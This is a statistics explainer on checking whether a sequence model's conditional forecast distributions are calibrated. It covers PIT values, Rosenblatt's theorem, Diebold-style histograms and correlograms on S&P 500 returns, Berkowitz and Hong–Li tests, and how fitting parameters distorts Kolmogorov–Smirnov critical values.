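# Testing whether a generative model's full conditional distributions are calibrated with the Rosenblatt transform

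## What it means for a full conditional distribution to be calibrated

A generative model of a sequence gives a probability distribution for each next value, such as tomorrow's temperature or next quarter's inflation, given the values that came before it. The model is well calibrated if these distributions agree with the outcomes that follow, so that events it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about a tenth of the time. The Rosenblatt transform, which dates from 1952, extends this idea from single probabilities to the whole distribution at every step. It replaces each observed value with the probability that the model gave to values no greater than that one. If the model is right, the resulting numbers are independent of each other and uniform between 0 and 1, which an analyst can test.

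Calibration is difficult to check because each distribution can be compared with only one outcome. Suppose a model gives tomorrow's temperature a normal distribution with mean 15 degrees and standard deviation 3, and the temperature turns out to be 19. About 91 per cent of the distribution lies below that value, but days that warm also occur when the model is correct. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, accept that nobody can assess an individual forecast, because there is only one observation to compare it with, though one can assess a collection of forecasts. The day after tomorrow, however, has a different distribution, perhaps centred on 11 degrees, so the temperatures from the two days must be put on a common scale before they can go in one histogram.

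### Conditional distributions and PIT values

The cumulative distribution function F of a quantity gives, for each number x, the probability F(x) of a value at or below x. A conditional distribution is the distribution of one quantity given the values of others. For a sequence x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, write Fₖ(x | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) for the cumulative distribution function of the k-th value given all the earlier ones, and p for the matching densities. The chain rule of probability joins these pieces into a distribution for the entire sequence:

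p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A model that gives every next-value distribution therefore also defines a joint distribution, even if only implicitly. That joint distribution is the reference law being tested.

The probability integral transform, or PIT, of an outcome y is u = F(y), the share of the forecast distribution at or below y. The 19-degree day has a PIT value of 0.91. *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria*, a 2008 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, gives the examples of an outcome at the forecast median, which has a PIT value of 0.5, and one at the 90th percentile, which has a PIT value of 0.9.

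If the outcome Y really follows F, and F is continuous and strictly increasing, then for any u between 0 and 1

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

That is the definition of a uniform variable. In words, a tenth of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, whatever its shape, and the same goes for any other slice. The centre, the spread and the units all drop out, so PIT values from a cold day and a warm day can share a histogram. (Outcomes with gaps between their possible values, such as counts or tokens, need a randomized version of the PIT.)

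### Rosenblatt's theorem

In 1952 the statistician Murray Rosenblatt, in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, applied the PIT to one coordinate after another, each time using the distribution given the coordinates already seen:

u₁ = F₁(x₁), u₂ = F₂(x₂ | x₁), …, uₙ = Fₙ(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

He showed that if the data follow the joint distribution these functions come from, and that distribution has a density, then u₁, …, uₙ are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. He proved this by changing variables in an integral. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives a version of the proof that shows more clearly why they are independent.

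Hold the past x₁, …, xₖ₋₁ fixed. If the model is right, the next value follows Fₖ given that past, and by the one-variable argument above its PIT value uₖ is uniform. Now change the past to something else. Fₖ changes, perhaps a great deal, but uₖ is still uniform by the same argument. Since the distribution of uₖ is the same for every past, uₖ is independent of the past. The earlier PIT values u₁, …, uₖ₋₁ are functions of the past, so uₖ is independent of them as well. Repeating the step for k = 2, 3, …, n gives

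P(U₁ ≤ a₁, …, Uₙ ≤ aₙ) = a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ,

which is what independent and uniform means.

One observed sequence is a single draw from an n-dimensional distribution, which is of little use for checking that distribution. If the model is correct, the Rosenblatt transform turns the sequence into n independent draws from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], so even one sequence can be used to test the model.

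The theorem requires the model's conditional distributions to be correct at every step, including the steps after the process changes. It does not require the process to be stationary, that is, to keep the same statistical behaviour over time, because the proof never compares one conditional distribution with another. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) includes an example in which the outcome at time t is normal with mean t and variance 1. The mean grows without limit, so the series has no long-run distribution, yet a forecaster who gives the correct normal distribution at each t obtains uniform PIT values.

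The converse also holds. Covington and Miller (2026) prove in *Order invariance of the generalized Rosenblatt transform on standard Borel spaces* that the transformed values are independent and uniform only if the data follow the reference law. If the two laws differ, the difference appears in the joint distribution of the first n PIT values for some finite n. A wrong model therefore cannot have PIT values that are jointly independent and uniform, although many wrong models have PIT values that pass a particular test.

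For normal distributions the transform has a closed form, and Rosenblatt wrote it out. With two coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1 and a correlation of ρ between them, u₁ = Φ(x₁) and

u₂ = Φ((x₂ − ρx₁) / √(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The second coordinate enters as its distance from the value that the first one predicts, in units of the spread that remains. Time supplies the order of the coordinates in a series; with several outputs at one moment the analyst has to choose it.

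### Three notions of calibration

"Calibrated" has several meanings in the literature, and they differ in which cases an analyst compares with the forecast.

Probabilistic calibration is the weakest of the three used here. It requires PIT values to be uniform when pooled over all forecasts. This has practical value, since it makes prediction intervals cover as often as they should: 90 per cent intervals between forecast quantiles contain 90 per cent of outcomes. Auto-calibration requires more. Among all the cases in which the forecast was a particular distribution F, the outcomes must follow F:

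P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y.

Collect every day on which the model gave a normal distribution with mean 15 and standard deviation 3, and the temperatures on those days should have that distribution. Full conditional calibration replaces the forecast by all the stated information Ω, for instance the entire past of the series:

P(Y ≤ y | Ω) = F(y) for every y.

The comparison is now among days with the same history, regardless of how the model used that history. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, explains that a forecast that is right given Ω is auto-calibrated, but an auto-calibrated forecast may use only part of Ω.

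Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, rank auto-calibration as the strongest notion of calibration that involves only forecasts and outcomes, and observe that conditioning on further variables makes it stronger. They also explain that auto-calibration is very hard to check except for yes-or-no outcomes, because a forecast distribution that can vary in several ways rarely comes up twice in the same form. Uniformity of the pooled PIT is easy to check, but it is a weak condition.

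How weak it is can be seen in a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. At each of 10,000 times, nature draws a state μ from a standard normal distribution and then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1), the normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four imaginary forecasters compete:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Probabilistic calibration | Auto-calibration | Full calibration given μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
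| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) every time | yes | yes | no |
| Unfocused | equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and a copy shifted one unit up or down at random | yes | no | no |
| Hamill's | at random: half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or too wide (variance 1.69) | almost | no | no |

All four forecasters produce PIT histograms that look flat. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always gives the long-run distribution of the outcomes, N(0, 2). Because her forecast never changes, conditioning on it selects every case, and N(0, 2) is correct over all cases. She is therefore auto-calibrated, even though her forecast contains no information specific to the current day.

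The unfocused forecaster fails in a subtler way. Suppose he gives an equal mixture of N(2, 1) and N(3, 1). Either μ was 2 and the shift went up, or μ was 3 and the shift went down. Under a standard normal distribution, states near 2 are about 12 times as common as states near 3, so when this forecast appears the outcome comes from N(2, 1) about 92 per cent of the time rather than half the time. For negative values of the same size the error is reversed, and the two errors cancel exactly in the pooled PIT. For Hamill's (2001) forecaster they cancel only approximately, but the cumulative distribution of the PIT values differs from the uniform one by at most 0.0032.

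Gneiting and colleagues called the result disconcerting because forecasters rely so heavily on the PIT, and proposed judging forecasts by their sharpness (how concentrated they are) subject to calibration. Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, replied that the example is unrealistic for time series and offered another in which existing methods do distinguish the forecasters. Their objection seems right, at least for most time series. In the simulation, the state μ is drawn independently at each step and does not affect later outcomes. The outcomes taken alone are therefore independent draws from N(0, 2), so the climatological forecaster is fully calibrated given past outcomes, and her PIT values are independent as well as uniform. She is miscalibrated only relative to μ, which the PIT values do not contain. In most real series the state persists, and ignoring it makes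 successive PIT values dependent.

Mitchell and Wallis use "complete calibration" to mean that PIT values are independent and uniform. Tsyplakov objected that this suffices only when the forecasts are based on the history of the series itself. If the forecaster also has other data, such as a second series or a weather map, they can ignore it and still produce independent, uniform PIT values. According to Wilkinson and Ferro, a forecast that uses only the information Ω equals the true distribution given Ω if and only if its PIT value is uniform and independent of everything in Ω. A claim of full conditional calibration must therefore specify the information being conditioned on, and a test must check whether the PIT values depend on any part of it.

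### A series with autocorrelation 0.8

The case in which Ω is the past of the series shows why uniformity is not enough. Take a normal series with mean 0 and variance 1 in which

xₜ = 0.8 · xₜ₋₁ + 0.6 · eₜ,

where the shocks eₜ are independent standard normal draws. The variance stays at 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and neighbouring values correlate at 0.8. A lazy model forecasts a standard normal distribution every time. Its PIT value is Φ(xₜ), and since each xₜ taken alone is standard normal, each PIT value is exactly uniform. In a long enough run the histogram is as flat as anyone could wish. The model is also auto-calibrated, for the same reason as the climatological forecaster.

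The lazy model is nevertheless badly wrong about the next value. After an observation of 1.5, the true distribution of the next value is N(1.2, 0.36), so the chance of a positive value is 97.7 per cent, but under the model it is 50 per cent. Suppose the next value is 0.3. Its PIT value under the lazy model is Φ(0.3) = 0.62, which is unremarkable. Under the true distribution it is Φ((0.3 − 1.2)/0.6) = Φ(−1.5) = 0.07, because a drop from 1.5 to 0.3 is sharp for this series.

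The error appears in the relation between one PIT value and the next. Write U = Φ(X) and V = Φ(Y) for two neighbouring PIT values, where X and Y have correlation ρ. The average of U·V is the probability that two fresh, independent standard normal draws Z₁ and Z₂ satisfy Z₁ ≤ X and Z₂ ≤ Y, or in other words that X − Z₁ and Y − Z₂ are both positive. Each difference has variance 2, and their covariance is ρ, so they correlate at ρ/2. For two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation r, the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Subtracting the product of the means, 1/4, leaves a covariance of arcsin(ρ/2)/(2π). A uniform variable has variance 1/12, and dividing by it gives

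correlation of U and V = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

At ρ = 0.8, the correlation between the model's PIT values is (6/π) · arcsin(0.4), about 0.79, so they retain almost all of the dependence that the model left out.

A model can also produce PIT values that are independent but not uniform. Suppose the outcomes are independent standard normal draws and the model gives them a standard deviation of 2. The PIT values are independent, but 82 per cent of them fall between 0.25 and 0.75, where a correct model would put half. This model would pass a check for independence alone, just as the previous one would pass a check for uniformity alone. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, therefore proposed checking for independence and uniformity jointly. In a later blog post, *Unconditional and Conditional Density Forecast Calibration*,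 Diebold (2021) described uniformity as the condition for unconditional calibration and independence as largely a matter of conditional calibration.

The independence requirement applies only to forecasts made one step ahead. Correct forecasts made several steps ahead generally give dependent PIT values, because neighbouring outcomes share shocks that nobody could have foreseen when the forecasts were made. Independence is also a much stronger condition than zero correlation. Tsyplakov shows this with a series in which each value determines the centre of the next through a complicated function. The function converts the value to its PIT, folds the scale at the middle, multiplies by a large whole number K, keeps only the fractional part, converts the result back to a normal value and shrinks it slightly. A small shock is then added. Each value is exactly standard normal, and neighbouring values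 are uncorrelated. For large K, the standard normal forecast passes the ordinary PIT tests, so an analyst would settle on it, although a forecaster who knew the function could predict each next value closely. Tsyplakov admits that the series is artificial. His remedy is to compare models by a proper scoring rule, a score whose average is best for the true distribution. This works for any kind of error, but only if somebody has thought of the better model.

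### The vocabulary of testing

The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, here that the reference law generated the data. A test is a rule for rejecting that claim. Its size is the probability that it rejects a correct model, usually set at 5 per cent. Its power is the probability that it rejects a particular wrong model, so power depends on how the model is wrong. In the autocorrelated series, a test based on the correlation of neighbouring PIT values has power close to 1 with only 100 observations, because the actual correlation is 0.79 and chance alone produces correlations of around 0.1. Against Tsyplakov's series, the same test has power barely above its size.

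The stated size holds only if the analyst fixes the model and the test before looking at the data. In an example from Covington and Miller, the outcome X is uniform on [0, 1], and the analyst sees it before choosing whether to measure from the bottom or the top of the scale, then keeps the smaller of X and 1 − X. If the test rejects when this value is below 0.05, it rejects a correct model 10 per cent of the time.

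A p-value measures how surprising the data are under the null hypothesis, here that the model is right. Formally, it is a statistic that, under this hypothesis, is at most α with probability at most α, for every α between 0 and 1. A test that rejects when the p-value is below 0.05 therefore rejects a correct model with probability at most 5 per cent.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is the standard check of uniformity. For each u between 0 and 1, it compares u with the fraction of PIT values at or below u, and the test statistic is the largest gap. In one dimension, this statistic has the same distribution under every continuous null hypothesis, so one table of critical values works for all models. That is not true in several dimensions. Rosenblatt had this test in mind, and his transform restores a common null distribution by converting every problem to the uniform case. For n independent values,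 the 5 per cent threshold is about 1.36/√n, or 0.0136 for n = 10,000. Hamill's forecaster has a maximum departure of 0.0032, which is well below that. The threshold falls to 0.0032 only when n reaches about 180,000.

The table also assumes independence, which matters for the joint condition. *An evaluation of tests of distributional forecasts* (Noceti, Smith and Hodges, 2003) describes independence and uniformity as dual hypotheses, but in practice dependence can make a test of uniformity fail. In the series with autocorrelation 0.8, the average of a long run of PIT values has about 8.7 times the variance it would have if the values were independent, so 250 values estimate the mean about as precisely as 29 independent ones. Their histogram can look lopsided by chance, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can then reject uniformity even though the marginal distribution is exactly uniform. The model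 should still be rejected, but for dependence rather than non-uniformity.

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose mean is at most 1 if the model is right. By Markov's inequality, it then reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so, as Pournaderi notes, rejecting the model when the e-value is 20 or more gives a test at the 5 per cent level. The simplest e-value is the probability density that a rival model gives the data, divided by the density under the tested model. For example, we can test the lazy standard normal model again, with N(0.8xₜ₋₁, 0.36) as the rival, by multiplying the ratios from each step. If the rival is true, the logarithm of the product grows by 0.51 a step on average, and about six steps are enough to pass 20. If the rival instead has an autocorrelation of −0.8, the same data drive the product towards zero, and the test does not reject the lazy model.

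## Daily US stock returns: the original test and serial dependence

The direction of tomorrow's stock return is hard to forecast, but its likely size is fairly easy to forecast because large moves, up or down, tend to cluster, as do quiet days. A model can therefore have the right long-run distribution of returns and still have the wrong distribution for tomorrow's return. This error may not show up at all in the correlation between neighbouring PIT values, which exposed the lazy model of the autocorrelated series. Diebold and colleagues had data of this kind in mind when they brought the Rosenblatt transform into econometrics. Financial firms were beginning to forecast the whole distribution of their portfolio values, and few methods existed for checking such forecasts.

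### Why test for the true distribution

Diebold and colleagues showed that no ranking of two wrong forecasts suits every user. In their setting, each user has a loss function L(a, y), which measures how bad action a is when the outcome is y, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast.

In their example the outcome is standard normal. The first user's loss is (y − a)², so the best action is the mean of y. The second user's loss is (y² − a)², so the best action is the mean of y². Now compare a normal forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 with another that has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The first user chooses 0 under the first forecast and 1 under the second, with true expected losses of 1 and 2. The second user chooses 4 and 2, when the right action is 1, and has expected losses of 11 and 3. The two users disagree about which forecast is better. (The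 paper writes the first forecast as N(0, 2). The 2 has to be a standard deviation, because with a variance of 2 both forecasts would give y² a mean of 2 and the second user would be indifferent.)

However, every user does at least as well in expectation with the true distribution as with any other forecast, because the action that minimises expected loss under the truth is at least as good as any other action. Diebold and colleagues therefore proposed testing whether a forecast is correct. In their 1997 working paper, they add that this argument covers only comparisons with forecasts that use the same information or less, so little can be said about which of two correct forecasts is preferable when neither's information set contains the other's. A rejection means that some user might do better with another forecast, but it does not show which user or by how much.

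### The proposition and the plots

Their proposition restates Rosenblatt's theorem for one-step forecasts. If each forecast density pₜ equals the true density fₜ of yₜ given all earlier values of the series, the PIT values are independent and uniform. They explain this result through prediction intervals. If the density forecasts are right, outcomes fall inside any interval taken from them with the stated probability, independently from one day to the next, and this holds for every interval at once. For longer horizons, they suggest splitting the PIT values into subseries.

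They also worked out the density of a PIT value when the forecast is wrong:

qₜ(u) = fₜ(y) / pₜ(y), where y = Pₜ⁻¹(u)

and Pₜ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. The height of the histogram at u is thus the true density divided by the forecast density at that quantile, averaged over the forecasts. Suppose the forecast is standard normal, but the returns follow a Student t distribution, which is bell-shaped with fatter tails, with 5 degrees of freedom and scaled to a variance of 1. The ratio is 1.23 at a return of zero, 0.71 at 1.5 standard deviations and 1.73 at 3. The histogram has a hump in the middle, a dip on each side and a narrow wing at each end, a shape that Diebold and colleagues call a butterfly.

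They preferred such plots to a single test because a test result gives little guidance on how to improve the model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test may reject because of the shape of the distribution, dependence over time or both. The dependence may also be too weak to matter in practice. They therefore drew a histogram with confidence limits for each bin. With 4,000 forecasts and 20 bins, each bin should contain about 200 values, give or take 27, if the model is correct.

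They check for dependence with correlograms, which plot the correlation between values k steps apart against k. They draw one for each of the first four powers of uₜ − ū, where ū is the average PIT value. Correlation in the first power points to errors in the forecast mean, in the second to errors in the variance, in the third to errors in the skewness, and in the fourth to errors in the weight of the tails. With 4,000 independent values, each estimated correlation should stay within about 0.03 of zero 95 per cent of the time.

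### Four forecasts of simulated returns

To see whether the plots find known faults, Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 returns from a GARCH process, a standard model of volatility in which today's variance hₜ depends on yesterday's return and yesterday's variance:

hₜ = 0.01 + 0.13 · yₜ₋₁² + 0.86 · hₜ₋₁.

The long-run variance is 1. After a return of 4 on a day of average variance, the next day's variance is 2.95, and the excess over 1 takes about 69 days to halve. The shocks have a Student t distribution, so returns have fat tails even when the variance is known. The models were fitted to the first 4,000 returns, and four forecasts were tested on the other 4,000.

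| Forecast | PIT histogram | Correlograms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal every time | clear butterfly | strong correlation in the second and fourth powers |
| Distribution of the first 4,000 returns, every time | almost flat | missed volatility still visible |
| GARCH with normal shocks | slight hump and slight peaks at the ends | no sign of missed volatility |
| GARCH with Student t shocks | no visible fault | no visible fault |

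In the second row, the forecaster estimated the long-run distribution of returns and issued it every day. The PIT histogram of this forecast has to be nearly flat, since the returns in the second half come from the same long-run distribution. An analyst who looked only at the histogram would prefer this forecast to the one in the third row, which tracks the volatility well and gets only the shape of the shocks wrong.

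A simpler series shows how the correlograms detect the problem. Half of all days are calm, with normal returns of standard deviation 1, and half are wild, with standard deviation 3. Each day has a 0.95 probability of being the same type as the day before. A forecaster who always issues the equal mixture of the two normal distributions gets exactly uniform PIT values. Neighbouring PIT values are also uncorrelated, because the type of day does not affect the sign of the return. But wild days push PIT values towards both ends of the scale. The average of (u − 1/2)² is 0.124 on wild days and 0.043 on calm ones, and its correlation from one day to the next is 0.27, far outside the limits for 4,000 values. The error matters to a bank because a loss that has a 1 per cent chance under the forecast has a 2 per cent chance on wild days and practically none on calm days.

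The third forecast, a GARCH model fitted with normal shocks, has the opposite fault. Its PIT values are close to independent but not uniform. Although the true shocks are not normal, the fit still gives good estimates of the variance equation in a large sample, so each PIT value is almost a fixed function of that day's shock. The working paper cautions that the type of dependence in the PIT values need not match the type the forecaster missed, and that a wrong shape might produce dependence even when the variance equation is right. A wrong shape can do this if the shape of the shocks changes over time, but here it is constant.

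Diebold and colleagues also proposed a correction for forecasts whose PIT values are independent but not uniform. The formula for qₜ implies that the true density is pₜ(y) · qₜ(Pₜ(y)), so a forecaster can estimate q from past PIT values and multiply the forecast density by the estimate. This would help the third forecast but would barely change the second, whose estimated q is already close to 1 everywhere.

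### Standard and Poor's 500 returns, 1979 to 1995

The real data were daily returns, including dividends, on the Standard and Poor's 500, an index of large US companies. Diebold and colleagues used the 4,133 trading days from July 1962 to the end of 1978 for fitting, then froze the parameters and forecast the next 4,298 days, from 2 January 1979 to 29 December 1995. They did not allow for estimation error because they expected it to be negligible in samples this large.

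The first forecast tested was the standard normal. Its histogram had the butterfly shape, and the correlograms of the second and fourth powers showed that it missed strong movements in volatility. The second model was a GARCH model with normal shocks, in which the mean also depends on the previous day's shock. Two standard model-selection criteria had favored it on the fitting data. Its correlograms showed no evidence of missed volatility, but its histogram still had a slight butterfly shape. Replacing the normal shocks with Student t shocks improved the histogram a little more, and the correlograms remained good.

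The variance equation removed the dependence, and the fatter tails then corrected part of the remaining error in shape. Diebold and colleagues did not try the fitted unconditional distribution on the index, so their only example of a flat histogram hiding volatility that the model missed comes from the simulation.

### Berkowitz's likelihood-ratio test

Plots are less useful to a regulator who must apply one rule to many banks, some with only a year or two of data. Banks commonly report value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed with a small probability, such as 1 per cent a day. Berkowitz (1999), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, describes the international rule of the time, which treated up to four losses above value at risk in 250 trading days as normal and penalised five or more. A bank with a correct model has five or more in about 11 per cent of years. If the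 true probability is 2 per cent, twice what the bank reports, it still avoids a penalty about 44 per cent of the time. Counting these losses discards most of the data, so Berkowitz proposed using the whole forecast distribution.

The test first converts each PIT value to a normal scale, zₜ = Φ⁻¹(uₜ). If the model is right, the zₜ are independent standard normal values. The alternative is a series with mean μ in which each value depends on the one before:

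zₜ − μ = ρ(zₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ,

where the εₜ are independent normal draws with variance σ². A correct model has μ = 0, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0. With T observations, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

L(μ, σ², ρ) = −½ log(σ²/(1 − ρ²)) − (1 − ρ²)(z₁ − μ)²/(2σ²) − ((T − 1)/2) log σ² − Σₜ₌₂ᵀ (zₜ − μ − ρ(zₜ₋₁ − μ))²/(2σ²).

The test statistic compares the values under the null hypothesis with the best-fitting ones, which carry hats:

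LR = −2[L(0, 1, 0) − L(μ̂, σ̂², ρ̂)].

If the model is correct, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the test rejects the model at the 5 per cent level when the statistic exceeds 7.81. A version for independence alone leaves the mean and variance free and tests only ρ, with one degree of freedom. Another version uses only the losses beyond the value at risk, including their sizes, to check whether the model predicts how bad the worst days are.

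Berkowitz reports good power with as few as 100 observations. For the earlier series with autocorrelation 0.8, zₜ equals xₜ under the lazy model, and LR increases by about 1.02 per observation, reaching around 100 after 100 observations.

This power comes from looking for only three kinds of error: a wrong mean, a wrong variance and correlation between neighbours. de Raaij and Raunig (2002), in *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests*, demonstrated the cost with 10,000 simulated GARCH series whose shocks followed a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. They also tried an extended version that lets zₜ depend on two past values and their squares. For comparison they ran a Jarque–Bera test, which checks whether skewness and tail weight match a normal distribution, and an ARCH test, which checks whether zₜ² depends on its own past. With 4,000 observations and a nominal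 size of 5 per cent, the rejection rates were:

| Wrong forecast | Berkowitz | Extended version | Jarque–Bera | ARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH with normal shocks | 2.0% | 2.7% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Normal with constant variance | 4.1% | 16.4% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Unconditional distribution | 2.5% | 8.1% | 0% | 99.3% |

In the first case the forecaster applies Φ and the test applies Φ⁻¹, so zₜ is the standardised shock. It has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with its neighbours, which are the only properties the Berkowitz test checks. In the third case zₜ is also normally distributed, and only the ARCH test detects the volatility that the forecast missed. The extended Berkowitz test does little better than the basic one because it relates past squares to the level of zₜ, but they affect its size. The ARCH test needs a long series. With 500 observations, it rejected the unconditional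 forecast only 32 per cent of the time.

The same thing happened with real Standard and Poor's 500 returns. De Raaij and Raunig tested 1,000 daily forecasts from April 1998 to February 2002. A normal forecast whose variance was the average squared return over the past 250 days passed the Berkowitz test with a p-value of 0.75, but the Jarque–Bera and ARCH tests both rejected it decisively. GARCH with normal shocks passed the Berkowitz and ARCH tests but failed Jarque–Bera. Only GARCH with Student t shocks passed all three. De Raaij and Raunig recommend using the Berkowitz test together with the other two. Ghalanos's software function for the test, *BerkowitzTest*, also reports the Jarque–Bera result, which can reveal a wrong shape but not the dependence in variance that the ARCH test checks for.

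*Comparing Density Forecast Models* (Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu, 2007) uses a test that also checks the shape of the distribution. The test lets zₜ depend on up to five of its past values and replaces the normal density of the standardised shocks with that density multiplied by the square of a polynomial, rescaled to integrate to 1. If the model is correct, the polynomial is constant. The paper applies the test to 80 combinations of volatility equation and shock distribution, using 1,700 daily forecasts for each of two US stock indices, the Standard and Poor's 500 and the NASDAQ. The test rejected all 80 at the 5 per cent level on both indices, including GARCH with Student t shocks, which had a p-value of 0.0001 on the Standard and Poor's 500.

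Bao and colleagues chose the number of past values and polynomial terms using the same PIT values they tested, which makes the p-values somewhat too small, though probably not by enough to reverse most of the rejections. The errors were also small. For the Student t model, the estimated average gain in log-likelihood from knowing the error was 0.0104 a day, so a rival forecaster who knew it in advance would need about 290 days for the likelihood ratio to reach 20, compared with six steps in the autocorrelated series. The wider test also holds the variance of the shocks constant, so an unconditional forecast that misses only changes in volatility can still pass it.

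### Hong and Li's joint density test

An analyst can estimate the joint density of two PIT values without specifying how they might depend on each other. If the model is right, uₜ and uₜ₋ⱼ are independent and uniform, so their joint density is 1 everywhere on the unit square. Hong and Li (2002) built a test on this fact in *Nonparametric specification testing for continuous-time models with application to spot interest rates*.

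Corradi and Swanson (2005), in *Predictive Density Evaluation*, set out the steps. The analyst replaces each observed pair with a small smooth bump of width h, called a kernel, and averages the bumps:

ĝⱼ(a, b) = (1/(n − j)) · Σₜ₌ⱼ₊₁ⁿ Kₕ(a, uₜ) · Kₕ(b, uₜ₋ⱼ),

where Kₕ(x, y) = k((x − y)/h)/h. One choice for k is k(v) = (15/16)(1 − v²)² for v between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Near the edges of the square part of each bump would fall outside, which would make the density look too low there. Hong and Li therefore divide by the share of the kernel that lies inside. The squared distance from a flat density is

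M̂(j) = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (ĝⱼ(a, b) − 1)² da db,

and the test statistic is

Q̂(j) = [h(n − j)M̂(j) − hA] / √V.

Here A is approximately the average of (n − j)M̂(j) under a correct model, which is not zero because a finite sample never gives a perfectly flat estimate. V depends only on the kernel. (Corradi and Swanson's formula omits the factor h, without which the spread of the statistic would grow as h shrinks.) In large samples from a correct model, Q̂(j) is approximately standard normal, so the test rejects the model at the 5 per cent level when Q̂(j) is above 1.645.

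This test can reject the unconditional forecast. In the series of calm and wild days, the joint density of neighbouring PIT values is 1.9 at each corner of the square, because one extreme return tends to follow another of either sign. It is about 1.2 in the centre and 0.55 at the middle of each side. The test can also reject a forecast whose distribution has the wrong shape, such as the GARCH model with normal shocks, because an uneven PIT histogram makes the joint density uneven too. A rejection therefore doesn't show whether the cause is serial dependence or the wrong shape. Corradi and Swanson describe follow-up tests by Hong that check uniformity without assuming independence, and independence without assuming uniformity.

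This more general test needs more data than the Berkowitz test to detect small departures, because its density estimate converges more slowly than the Berkowitz test's three parameter estimates. However, errors in the model's own fitted parameters don't affect the test's limiting distribution. The analyst also has to choose the bandwidth h, which limits how fine a pattern the test can detect. In Tsyplakov's artificial series, the pairs lie close to steep zigzag lines. When K is large, these lines are much closer together than h, so the kernel smooths them into a nearly flat surface.

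Each statistic also covers only one lag, and a series can be dependent even when every pair of its values is independent. Suppose the first two PIT values are independent and uniform, and each later value is the fractional part of the sum of the two before it. Every pair of values is then independent and uniform, so the joint density is 1 at every lag, but any two consecutive values determine all the later ones. Estimating the joint density of three consecutive values would reveal this dependence, but would need far more data for the same precision.

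## A normal model with fitted parameters: when the reference is estimated

Diebold and colleagues fitted their stock-return models on one period, tested them on another and ignored the error in the fitted parameters. Many analysts have too little data to split, so they fit a model, compute its PIT values on the same observations and compare the test statistic with standard critical values. The reference distribution then depends on the data being tested, so Rosenblatt's theorem no longer applies. A normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance is enough to show how much this matters.

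### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after fitting a mean and variance

Suppose an analyst draws 100 independent observations from a normal distribution, computes their mean x̄ and standard deviation s, and converts each observation to the PIT value Φ((xᵢ − x̄)/s). The ordinary 5 per cent threshold for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, given in Real Statistics' *Hypothesis Testing* as 1.36/√n, is 0.136 for n = 100. Lilliefors (1967) pointed out that the standard table is not valid when the parameters are estimated from the sample, and produced a new one by simulation. A later version of that table, in Perktold's (2011) *Source code for statsmodels.stats._lilliefors*, lists a 5 per cent value of 0.089 for n = 100.

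The same table gives 0.122 as the 0.1 per cent critical value, so an analyst who uses 0.136 rejects a correct normal model in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples, instead of the stated 50 in 1,000. The approximation formula in Perktold's code gives a true rejection rate of about 1 in 10,000.

The size is so small because the fitted distribution follows the accidents of the sample. Consider the number of observations below the centre of the distribution. If the analyst knows the true mean μ, this number has a standard deviation of 5 for n = 100. Suppose that by chance 58 observations lie above μ. The sample mean is then probably above μ too, and it splits the sample more evenly than μ does. In a large sample, with Fₙ(x) for the share of observations at or below x and φ for the standard normal density,

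Fₙ(x̄) − ½ ≈ [Fₙ(μ) − ½] + φ(0)(x̄ − μ)/σ.

The two terms on the right are negatively correlated, and n times the variance of their sum is

1/4 − 2φ(0)² + φ(0)² = 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091,

compared with 0.25 when the mean is known. The standard deviation of the count falls from 5 to 3.

More data does not help, because both terms shrink at the same rate. Capasso, Alessi and colleagues (2008), in *On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics*, simulated the 5 per cent critical values, multiplied by roughly √n, with 10,000 samples for each size:

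| Sample size | Mean and variance estimated on each sample | Mean and variance known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.865 | 1.348 |
| 100 | 0.897 | 1.359 |
| 1,000 | 0.912 | 1.361 |
| 5,000 | 0.912 | 1.361 |

The critical values differ more for the Anderson–Darling statistic, which averages the squared differences between the empirical and model distribution functions, with extra weight on the tails. At n = 100, the critical value is 0.74 with fitted parameters and 2.47 with known parameters.

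A test that almost never rejects a correct model also misses wrong ones. Suppose the data follow a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal distribution. Its cumulative distribution function differs by at most 0.062 from that of a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The uncorrected threshold falls to 0.062 at about 480 observations, and the corrected one at about 210. *A Cautionary Note on the Use of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test for Normality*, a climate research paper, calls the uncorrected test's errors systematic and drastic.

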